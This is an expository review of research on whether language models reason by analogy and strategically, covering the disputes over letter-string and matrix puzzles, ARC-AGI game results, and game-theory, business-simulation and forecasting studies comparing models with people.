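Keith Holyoak, who had run the fortress and tumour experiments four decades earlier, was one of three psychologists who gave similar problems to GPT-3, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-4. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) concluded in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of analogy problem without training on them, often as well as university students or better. Critics then tested GPT-3 and its successors on *counterfactual tasks*, which are familiar puzzles with the rules or symbols changed so that remembered answers no longer work. The models did much worse on several of these tasks, while people did not. The two sides still disagreed about what those failures meant.

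### Letters, digits and a mule

Webb and colleagues used four-term word puzzles and three other kinds of problem. The later dispute was mostly about the other three, because both sides accept that the word puzzles are easy for language models.

*Letter strings* are short analogy puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell devised for studying computer models of thought. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what does *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Harder problems add what Webb and colleagues call generalisations, which are differences between source and target that the solver has to account for. In the target *iijjkkll*, the letters come in pairs, and the intended answer is *iijjkkmm*. Some problems combine three generalisations, as in *llxkkxjjxiix*, which has paired letters in reverse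 order with an *x* after each pair. These puzzles have no single correct answer, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the experimenters' intended answer.

*Digit matrices* are grids of numbers with one cell missing. Webb and colleagues wrote them for the study, copying the kinds of rules found in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test that uses shapes. Here are an easy one from the study and a harder one, made up for illustration, that combines two of its rules:

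$$\begin{matrix} 3 & 5 & 7\\ 1 & 3 & 5\\ 5 & 7 & ? \end{matrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{matrix} 9\,2 & 5\,8 & 7\,4\\ 8\,8 & 4\,4 & 6\,2\\ 7\,4 & 3\,2 & ? \end{matrix}$$

The first answer is 9, because the numbers rise by two along each row. In the second grid, the left digit falls by one down each column, and the right digits in every row are 2, 4 and 8 in some order, so the missing cell is 5 8.

The *story analogies* came from experiments by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus. In one story, Julius the mule sees some pears on a window sill, suspects they are rotten and wants to find out, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver then reads two stories about a girl named Cindy, who finds some records she can't afford. In one, Cindy suspects the records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but they cost too much. In the other, she wants the records, gets over her disappointment and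 then decides they are probably boring. Both stories have equally different characters and objects from the mule's, but only the first has the same causes in the same order as the mule's.

On the digit matrices, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) beat the average of 40 students on every type of problem. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times theirs when it had to write the answer and 6.3 times when it chose from eight options. An odds ratio of 1.9 is a moderate advantage. If students got 60% right, GPT-3 would get about 74%. On letter strings the odds ratio was 1.8, mostly because GPT-3 did better on problems with no generalisations. The types of letter string that students found hard also tended to be hard for GPT-3 (correlation 0.70). The correlation was weaker for the matrices (0.39).

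The students did clearly better than GPT-3 on the stories. Of 54 students, 15 chose the right story every time. GPT-3 was not reliably better than guessing when it chose between stories that differed from the source on the surface. GPT-4, which Webb and colleagues tested briefly, did better.

They also gave GPT-3 the tumour problem, with a control that the two-story business study lacked. With no story, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After reading about the general and the fortress, it proposed converging rays and could list how the story corresponded to the problem. When two unrelated stories accompanied the fortress story, it suggested the injection again. When they told it to consider the earlier stories, it picked the fortress story and solved the problem. GPT-4 depended on the hint in much the same way when it worked on the factory problem.

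These were informal trials with very few runs. Still, GPT-3 didn't produce the well-known solution until it had the story, so it probably wasn't just recalling the answer. GPT-3 did worse on a children's puzzle about moving gumballs to a bowl out of reach. It could correctly match the parts of the puzzle to a story about a genie moving jewels, but its plans for moving the gumballs made no mechanical sense.

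### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that nobody could show the problems were new to GPT-3. Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review that web pages discuss letter strings. Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for examples of such puzzles and got some. They call this only circumstantial evidence, because ChatGPT was trained on more data than GPT-3.

Their experiment is more informative. They gave GPT-3 and 121 students at the University of Washington letter-string problems with a made-up alphabet, *xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse*, printed above each one. They also increased the step from one letter to two. In the new alphabet, if *xylk* changes to *xylb*, then *tnjr* should change to *tnja*, because *b* comes two places after *k* and *a* comes two places after *r*.

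The students did about as well on the new versions as on the ordinary problems. Taylor Webb, the first author of the original study, had expected the new versions to be much harder for people as well. GPT-3's accuracy was below 10% on four of the six types of problem. It was more accurate on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and putting letters back in order, which can be solved by removing or rearranging letters already in the string.

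Hodel and West take those two types as evidence that GPT-3 could at least process the strange alphabet. Their other evidence is weaker. They treated GPT-3 as able to handle a single change if it kept 30% of its original accuracy, and even by that standard it failed at finding the preceding letter in the new alphabet. Some of its failures may therefore reflect trouble with the alphabet itself. They also warn against using human performance as the standard. They write that adults would outscore children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason about new problems.

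Lewis and Mitchell (Mitchell co-invented the letter strings) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with a list of symbols. They tested 263 people online, along with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives accuracy averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
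| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

On the simplest problems, people's accuracy hardly depended on the alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became stranger, and most of all with symbols. The averages probably understate this difference, because symbol problems accounted for 14% of people's answers in the top row but less than 2% of the models'.

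People did worse in the lower rows. A single generalisation cut their accuracy by more than half, and they also struggled with it on symbol alphabets. With three generalisations, neither people nor models did well on any alphabet, including the ordinary one. A solver that already fails with the ordinary alphabet has little accuracy left to lose, so these problems are almost no help in testing who depends on familiar material. GPT-3's 33% is also slightly too high, because Lewis and Mitchell no longer had access to GPT-3 when they ran the symbol problems with one generalisation.

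The researchers checked whether the models understood the altered alphabets by asking for the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, even for letters that had moved, and the preceding one at least 97% of the time. When the given letter or its neighbour had moved, GPT-3 named the next letter correctly 82% of the time. GPT-4 therefore had the information it needed for the simplest problems but often didn't use it.

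### A blank in the middle

In the original digit matrices, the blank was always in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random cell in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another. They tested 301 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

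Moving the blank lowered each model's accuracy by 33 percentage points but did not lower people's. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it could parse the layout. GPT-3.5 located it correctly in six of the nine.

A likely cause is that language models learn by predicting the next word. When the blank is in the last cell, the model only has to continue the sequence, as it does in training, but when the blank is in the middle, it must read to the end and then work out what belonged further back. The rule is the same, and the grid with the moved blank can even be easier, since a complete last row may reveal the rule. This weakness concerns the format of the problem and doesn't suggest that the models had memorised particular matrices, which Webb and colleagues had written from scratch.

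The symbol version is also evidence against memorisation. A solver that depended on familiar strings of digits should have done far worse with symbols, but both models lost only about two points and still beat people by about nine. The comparison is imperfect because symbols have no natural order, so Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out the rules in which numbers rise or fall, which both students and GPT-3 had found relatively hard. People did slightly worse on symbol matrices with three rules, and the models did slightly worse on those with logical rules.

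### Which story comes first

A solver could pick the right answer to the story problems by matching sentences, without comparing causes. The right story about Cindy follows the story about Julius almost sentence by sentence, while the wrong story doesn't. For example, "These pears seem to be rotten" corresponds to "These records look really bad". Lewis and Mitchell therefore paraphrased the right story in each of the 18 problems, and separately tested whether the order of the candidates mattered.

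| | Right story first | Right story second | Both orders, original | Both orders, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 78% | 78% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 72% | 86% | 72% |

The order of the stories made no difference to people. GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first but on only 13 when it came second, so it solved 13 in both orders. The data from the original study show a similar bias (16 and 11).

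Paraphrasing the stories lowered GPT-4's score by 14 points and people's by 8. Lewis and Mitchell present this as a possible sign of fragility, but they say that 18 stories are too few to show whether the difference is real. GPT-4's loss amounts to five answers out of 36, and it still scored 72% on the paraphrased stories, compared with 70% for people. The story tests show that GPT-4, unlike people, was biased towards the first answer, but they don't show that it was worse at finding the analogy.

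People clearly outperformed the models on a larger collection of stories. For *ARN* (Analogical Reasoning on Narratives), Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) built about 1,100 problems in which a solver reads a story and picks which of two others is analogous to it. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb, such as "no pain, no gain". The right and wrong stories can each be near the first one, with similar characters and places, or far from it. The hardest of the four combinations pairs a far analogy with a near distractor.

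All the models that Sourati and colleagues tested could recognise most near analogies. On far analogies, GPT-4 without worked examples scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that something biased it towards the wrong story, most likely surface similarity. Worked examples and instructions to reason in steps helped, but the best model's accuracy was still only halfway between chance and human accuracy.

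This seems to conflict with GPT-4's 86% on Gentner's far analogies. The distractors probably explain the difference. Both stories about Cindy share their characters and objects, so surface similarity favours neither, whereas in ARN it often favours the wrong story. The two sets also define an analogy differently. Sharing a proverb links two stories more loosely than sharing a chain of causes. Two stories about effort and reward may have different plots, so some of the models' "errors" could be defensible readings. However, people faced the same ambiguity and did much better.

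### Letting GPT-4 count

The original team, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, answered its critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To see that *m* comes two places after *v* in an unfamiliar list of 26 letters, a solver has to locate both letters and compare their positions, and language models of the time were known to be bad at counting items in a list.

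To separate the two skills, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short computer programs. They didn't tell it to use them. In one problem with Hodel and West's alphabet, *qahv* changes to *qahm*, and the target is *kwbf*. GPT-4 solved it in three steps:

1. It wrote code that replaced each letter with its position, turning the source into 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17 (programmers count from zero).
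2. It inferred that the first three letters stay the same and the last moves two places along.
3. It ran code that applied this rule to *kwbf* and answered *kwbt*, which is correct.

With code, GPT-4 did about as well as the people in the study. Without code, it did significantly worse. Of the people, 99 were given problems with steps of one and another 97 were given problems with steps of two. People also found the larger step harder, which doesn't fit Hodel and West's report that their students coped equally well with every version.

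The average conceals large differences between types of problem. Webb and colleagues list GPT-4's errors for each type, from which the number of correct answers follows, out of ten in each cell:

| Type of problem | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 10 | 9 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 8 | 8 |
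| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |
| All types | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

The one correct answer in the top row is the best evidence for the counting explanation. GPT-4 used code to measure the step only in the problem it got right. In the nine it got wrong, it assumed a step of one.

GPT-4 failed all 20 problems with a letter out of place, but many of its wrong answers followed a rule that also fitted the source. For example, *xklyw* changes to *xylkw*. The intended rule is to sort the letters by the made-up alphabet, but "swap the second and fourth letters" describes the change equally well and gives a different answer for the target. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. These answers are less abstract than the intended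 ones, but they are analogies of a sort.

Hodel and West's problems may have been in this GPT-4's training data, which ran to December 2023, after they were published. Webb and colleagues repeated the test with a second made-up alphabet and got nearly the same result. Without code, an older GPT-4 whose training data ended before the problems appeared did about as badly as the newer one.

A more serious difficulty is that the two conditions differed in more than the use of code. GPT-4 without code had instructions to give only the answer, while the version with code was free to reason in writing and usually did so at length. Its advantage may therefore come partly from working in steps. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of code.

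Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting argument altogether. They argue that a solver needs to know only which letter comes after *b*, not that *b* is the sixth letter of the alphabet. Hofstadter and Mitchell had meant letter strings to exclude arithmetic, so turning letters into numbers goes against the purpose of the test. Lewis and Mitchell add that the code helped mainly where numbers make the pattern obvious, as the table shows.

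Each side is right about different problems. Poor counting convincingly explains many failures on problems with steps of two, where the solver must notice a gap in an unfamiliar list. It doesn't explain failures on the simplest problems, with steps of one, because GPT-4 could name the next letter in an altered alphabet every time someone asked for it. On those problems, GPT-4 failed to look the letter up without being asked, much like the people who could use the fortress story as soon as somebody mentioned it. Poor counting also doesn't explain the failures on problems with a moved blank, because finding the gap in a row of identical digits requires no counting.

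The results with code show that GPT-4 could find a relation, express it in general terms and apply it to new letters, often with an accurate explanation. But it did this by converting a strange alphabet into whole numbers, a much more familiar sequence. This is a sensible approach, and people do similar things, but it is weaker evidence than solving the problem without the conversion, which removes most of what made the task counterfactual.

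### Reasoning models and irrelevant detail

None of the models in this dispute was a reasoning model. Letter strings have since become easier even for small models, at least in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), mainly a study of what happens inside such models, reports that two of them largely solved "next letter" problems after two examples. "Previous letter" problems were harder. One of the models got the changed letter right only 24% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. The alphabet appears in text far more often forwards than backwards, so familiarity still seems to matter.

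Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on Raven-type matrices written out as numbers. Each number stands for an attribute of a shape, such as its colour, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight. They then made the puzzles harder in four ways. Rows grew from three panels to ten, and attributes could take up to 1,000 values instead of ten. Some puzzles added ten irrelevant attributes with random values. Others blurred the values, giving each one as a set of probabilities over three neighbouring numbers. The same group's shorter paper, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, separates the effects:

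| | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard puzzles | 87% | 81% |
| Longer rows and more values | 81% | 83% |
| The same, with ten irrelevant attributes | 70% | 77% |
| The same, with blurred values | 76% | 63% |
| The same, with both | 17% | 23% |

Guessing would score 12.5%. Longer rows and larger numbers made little difference to either model, which is hard to explain by memory, since very few puzzles with ten panels in a row can have been in the training text. GPT-4 fell from 93% to 77% on the same change, and on attributes that followed a rule of arithmetic it fell from 74% to 8%. (Those figures come from earlier work that seems to have had GPT-4 write the missing panel rather than choose it, so the comparison with the reasoning models is rough.)

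The collapse in the last row is surprising because a simple method would undo both changes. The true value always had a probability above one half, so a solver could take the most likely number and ignore the other two. It could then discard every attribute that followed no rule. Either complication alone lowered the models' accuracy by 5 to 20 points, but together they lowered it by about 60. o3-mini wrote two and a half times as much reasoning on these puzzles as on the clean ones and still did little better than chance. ARLC, a program the same researchers built for such matrices, still scored 88%, but it came with a template for the rules.

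This failure differs from GPT-3's because the noisy matrices kept the same rules but made them harder to find, whereas the shuffled alphabet took away a familiar sequence. The managers in the drone example also have to decide which features of a case matter, and GPT-4's tendency to claim both stories suggests that it couldn't or didn't do this. However, both reasoning models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

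### Games without instructions

The best recent evidence on unfamiliar problems comes from the ARC Prize foundation's ARC-AGI tests. ARC-AGI-2 resembles letter-string puzzles. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to make the same change to a new grid. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the foundation's competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

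ARC-AGI-3 is less like a classic analogy problem. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out by trial what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it, and then use what it has learned on later levels. People can solve all of the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with a human baseline. A model can finish a level and still lose points for using too many actions, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that it finished 60% of the games.

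| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 79% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

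The gap between the two setups has raised a new version of the argument about GPT-4 and code. A setup, or harness, is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses it when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The model solved all six levels of one game with these settings, while no leading model had got past the first level under the official ones.

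In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the software for the score. But according to ARC Prize, the adapted setup preserves the model's own work and adds nothing about the games. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and we wouldn't take their results as a measure of how well they reason. In this respect, the adapted setup is easier to defend than the code in the 2024 reply, which supplied a skill that GPT-4 lacked. Thinking time also mattered much less when Astra's earlier reasoning was preserved. From medium to maximum effort, its scores stayed between 98% and 100% in the adapted setup but rose from 39% to 63% in the standard one.

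These results rule out the broad claim that language models can only solve puzzles resembling their training text. The games are new and come without examples, yet models' scores rose from almost zero to near the top of the scale in about six months. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would explain some of the rapid improvement, but a player still has to discover each game's rules by playing it.

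How the models solve these problems also bears on the older dispute. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules in a shorthand of its own, then planned its moves from them. GPT-4 had done something similar on a small scale when it turned letters into positions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive but says the key question is how robust this ability is. Lewis and Mitchell's method would help to answer it. Researchers could keep the rules of a game but change its colours, layout and controls, add moving objects that do nothing, and see whether the number of actions stays the same.

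## Games, simulations and forecasts as tests of strategic reasoning

Researchers can most easily separate a game's rules from its appearance when the game is very small. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, represents such a game as a table of payoffs. The payoffs are the structure, and the story around them, such as one about rival firms or old friends, is the surface. A player who responds only to structure will make the same choice in every story, but a different one when the payoffs change in a way that matters.

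### One payoff table, several stories

In this example, two players each choose C or D without knowing the other's choice. The table gives your points, with the other player's in brackets.

| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| You choose C | 5 (5) | 2 (10) |
| You choose D | 10 (2) | 3 (3) |

If the other player chooses C, you get 10 points for D and 5 for C. If the other player chooses D, you get 3 for D and 2 for C. More generally, if the other player chooses C with probability $q$, the average advantage of D is

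$$(3 + 7q) - (2 + 3q) = 1 + 4q$$

which is never less than one point. The same is true for the other player, so two players who each maximise their own points get 3 each, although they could have had 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which C stands for "cooperate" and D for "defect".

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, put this table into five stories. In one, two chief executives choose business strategies before a meeting, and in another, two friends choose a code of conduct. The other three involve diplomats, colleagues competing for promotion, and industry leaders setting environmental policy. Lorè and Heydari also varied the payoffs separately from the stories by rearranging the same four numbers in the table. Swapping the 5 and the 10 makes mutual cooperation the best outcome for both players. Swapping the 2 and the 3 makes cooperating the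 better reply to a player who defects.

They ran each of three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2) 300 times on each of the 20 combinations of story and payoffs. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) later estimated the cooperation rates for two of the stories from the published charts. Each cell below gives the rate in the business story, then the rate in the friends story.

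| Game | Better choice | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always D | 9%, 32% | 0%, 99% | 3%, 91% |
| Snowdrift (2 and 3 swapped) | The opposite of the other player's | 13%, 34% | 0%, 99% | 14%, 93% |
| Stag hunt (5 and 10 swapped) | The same as the other player's | 17%, 34% | 82%, 100% | 57%, 100% |
| Prisoner's delight (both swapped) | Always C | 19%, 43% | 100%, 100% | 86%, 100% |

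In the business story, GPT-4 responded strongly to the payoffs. It never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and always did in the prisoner's delight. In the friends story it cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs. The two stories, each used on its own, would have led experimenters to opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4 responds to payoffs.

Averaged over the three models and four games, the friends story raised cooperation by 44 percentage points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report 31 points because they shrank every effect by 30% as a precaution. GPT-3.5's choices changed least between the stories, but it usually defected even in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating earns more points whatever the other player does. In one explanation, it treated 2 points as more than 3. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues therefore distinguish robustness, which means making the same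 choices in every story, from competence.

GPT-4 also drew a mistaken analogy when asked to justify its choice in a stag hunt. It called the game a classic prisoner's dilemma, which is much more famous but has a different structure. It still chose C, and the reasons it gave fit the stag hunt.

The friends story, however, changes the players' goal as well as the surface details. The executives want the largest profit for their firms, while the friends want whatever is "most beneficial for your friendship", with points as a subjective score. Cooperating might be a sensible reading of that goal, although the instructions in both stories also asked for the highest possible score. A wish for equal treatment would explain cooperation between the friends, but a wish to maximize their combined points would not, since a cooperator and a defector together get 12 points and two cooperators get only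 10. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not work through the payoffs in writing.

People also respond to how a game is described. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which people played the same game differently depending on whether its name referred to Wall Street or to a community. Their own study had no human players, so it doesn't show whether people would have reacted as strongly as GPT-4.

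Later designs keep the goal fixed. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the model is always told to maximise its points, but the choices are labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect" in one version and "Cooperate fairly" and "Exploit the other person for personal gain" in another. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses the neutral labels "Option A" and "Option B".

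*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) provides clearer evidence that language models are sensitive to payoffs. The models received a score for how similar the other player was to them, and tended to cooperate once the score was high enough. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference, but raising the benefit that a cooperator gives the other player made the models cooperate at lower similarity scores.

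A simple calculation predicts both results. Suppose cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player $b$, and that the other player makes the same choice with probability $s$. Cooperating earns $sb - c$ on average and defecting earns $(1-s)b$, so cooperating is better when

$$s > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{c}{b}\right)$$

Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves $c/b$ unchanged, so the threshold stays the same. Raising $b$ from twice to five times the cost lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.6. The models may not have calculated anything like this, but a fixed habit of cooperating or defecting would not have produced the pattern.

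### Guessing what others will guess

In the *beauty contest* game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that most other readers will pick.

If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. If everyone thinks that far ahead, the average is 33 and the best choice is 22. A third step leads to 15. After $k$ steps the guess is

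$$g_k = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which approaches zero. If all players choose zero, nobody can do better by changing their own number, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. But zero is a good choice only if the other players also go most of the way. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 laboratory experiment, students' guesses averaged 36.73, and two-thirds of that is about 24. Readers who entered two newspaper contests went further, with averages of 25.47 and 22.08, according to *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026).

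Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, described a comparison of people and models on this game and called the models "hyper-rational". The comparison came from *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), which gave five models 16 versions of the game from earlier human experiments and collected 50 answers per model for each version. In the version based on Nagel's, the model played against 17 undergraduates. The last column compares each average guess with the number that would have won if those students had guessed 36.73 on average.

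| | Average guess | Distance from the winning number |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 36.73 | 12 too high |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.24 | 2 too low |
| GPT-4o | 22.01 | 2 too low |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.22 | 8 too low |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.86 | 9 too low |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.80 | 20 too low |

All five models guessed lower than the students. The two GPT-4o models came closest to winning against these students because they reasoned only one step further than most of them. Alekseenko and colleagues describe lower guesses as more sophisticated. Llama played best by that standard, but its average guess was further from winning than the students' own.

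It was also unclear whether the models were meant to play well or to imitate a student. The instructions asked the model to choose a number but told it that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A faithful imitation of a student would guess about 37, while a good player would guess about 24. By these standards, GPT-4o played well but imitated students poorly. Because a model can score better by acting less like a person, beating people on a test of strategy doesn't show that it reasons as they do.

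All five models adjusted to their opponents, guessing lower against game theorists than against first-year students, as people had in the original experiments. Gemini's average guess fell from 23 to 7, while people's fell from 29 to 19.

Alekseenko and colleagues also tested a version of the game in which only the story changed, to a television show where contestants put stones into a pot. They conclude that the main results held up, and the ordering of the models did stay much the same. But some individual results changed considerably, such as GPT-4o's average against the game theorists, which dropped from 21 to 8.

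With two players, the game has a simple solution that requires no guess about the opponent. If the players choose $a$ and $b$, the target is $(a+b)/3$, which is below the midpoint $(a+b)/2$ unless both chose zero. The lower number is therefore always closer, and a player who picks zero can't lose. GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, graded the 500 model answers to the two-player versions and found that none explained this. In the human experiment, 10% of students and 37% of conference-goers chose zero, but this isn't quite comparable because they didn't have to explain why zero was safe. Llama averaged 0.88 against the conference audience, so it usually made the right choice without giving the right reason.

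Results also depend heavily on the model. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, the model agents reasoned only zero to one step ahead, fewer than people did in earlier experiments. When Alekseenko and colleagues tested Llama models of different sizes on the two-thirds game, the smallest model's guesses averaged 53 and the largest model's averaged 18. Small models may not reason ahead at all, and the training data of large ones may have included the "correct" answer, zero.

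Newer models don't clearly predict people better. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models and the older GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, in games against records of human players. GPT-4.1 won 17% of its games, the joint highest rate, while Claude Opus 5 won 16%, GPT-5.6 Sol 10% and GPT-5.4 8%. Models may struggle partly because they underestimate how much people differ. Across nine tasks in predicting human behaviour, the leading general-purpose models' answers had only 53% to 70% of the spread of people's.

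### A contest with no safe choice

The Colonel Blotto game has no single best plan, so players depend even more on judging their opponents. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a Blotto tournament in which each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. The player who assigns more trips to a state wins it, and the player who wins more states wins the match.

An even split of about 11 trips per state is easy to think of but also easy to beat by giving up one state and adding a trip to each of the others. The most successful plans concentrated on five states and left a few trips for the other four. When 207 human plans competed against 207 from language models, human plans took all of the top ten places. Of the human plans, 48% concentrated on five states, compared with 19% of the models' plans. Another 27% of the models' plans were close to an even split, compared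 with 7% of the human plans.

Humans outperformed models on average, as the title claims. Every plan played every other plan once, so the total number of points was fixed, and the published averages imply about 238 points per human plan and 175 per model plan. But the four best models beat the average participant, with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 294 points, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268. Much smaller models in the pool lowered the models' average.

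### Running a battery company

A business strategy takes years to play out, and new information arrives along the way. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested AI under these conditions with Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a company for eight periods and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. Allen and McDonald combined total profit, total revenue, and final revenue from the new technology into one score.

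The study ran 34 models through the simulation and compared them with 249 past MBA students. Early models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. More advanced models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. These models earned high profits from the established technology but invested too little in the new one.

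This decline depends partly on how the score is calculated. The score counts final revenue from the new technology separately because it represents the company's future, and a player who cared only about profit within the eight periods might reasonably neglect it. The result still matters because every model was scored the same way, and the smaller models combined profit with growth.

Allen and McDonald hid identifying details so that the models would treat the exercise as new. This makes a published solution harder to recall, but a model could still recognise the situation. Clayton Christensen, who helped create the simulation, is famous for arguing that established companies fail by neglecting new technologies. A model that knew this argument could apply it without analysing the company. But the newest models erred by going against the argument, so remembering it can't explain their results.

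### Forecasting which projects would raise money

Testing predictions of outcomes that nobody knows yet guards much better against contamination. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while fundraising was still open, and posted them publicly before the results came in.

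The models and the human participants worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written from the project pages. Each model predicted which project in a pair would raise more money and was given every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. Each of 346 managers made three of these comparisons, and the researchers pooled their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects, on camera and without digital tools.

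The rank correlation below is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relationship.

| | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

(Csaszar and colleagues give the best investor's accuracy as roughly 60% in other passages.)

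Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and that comparison is between the best of about 20 models and the best of only three investors. But several GPT-5 models also scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on one model scoring well by chance. In a second sample of 26 projects, which had no human forecasters, the models were slightly less accurate, but the strongest ones still did well.

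The managers look much better by another measure. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so an investor mainly needs to find the few big successes. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor and 19% for random picks. Several models' picks raised more than 83%. The managers' ranking pooled judgments from hundreds of people with different standards, and a single manager who judged every pair might have ranked the projects better or worse.

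Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. This suggests that human judgment does not always improve a model's suggestions, although the investor and the model never discussed the projects or exchanged reasons.

Csaszar and colleagues also cite the two-story study as evidence that models beat people at matching analogies. But according to the study's own summary for Technology and Innovation Management, a division of the Academy of Management, models were better than people at finding candidate analogies but not at matching them to the problem.

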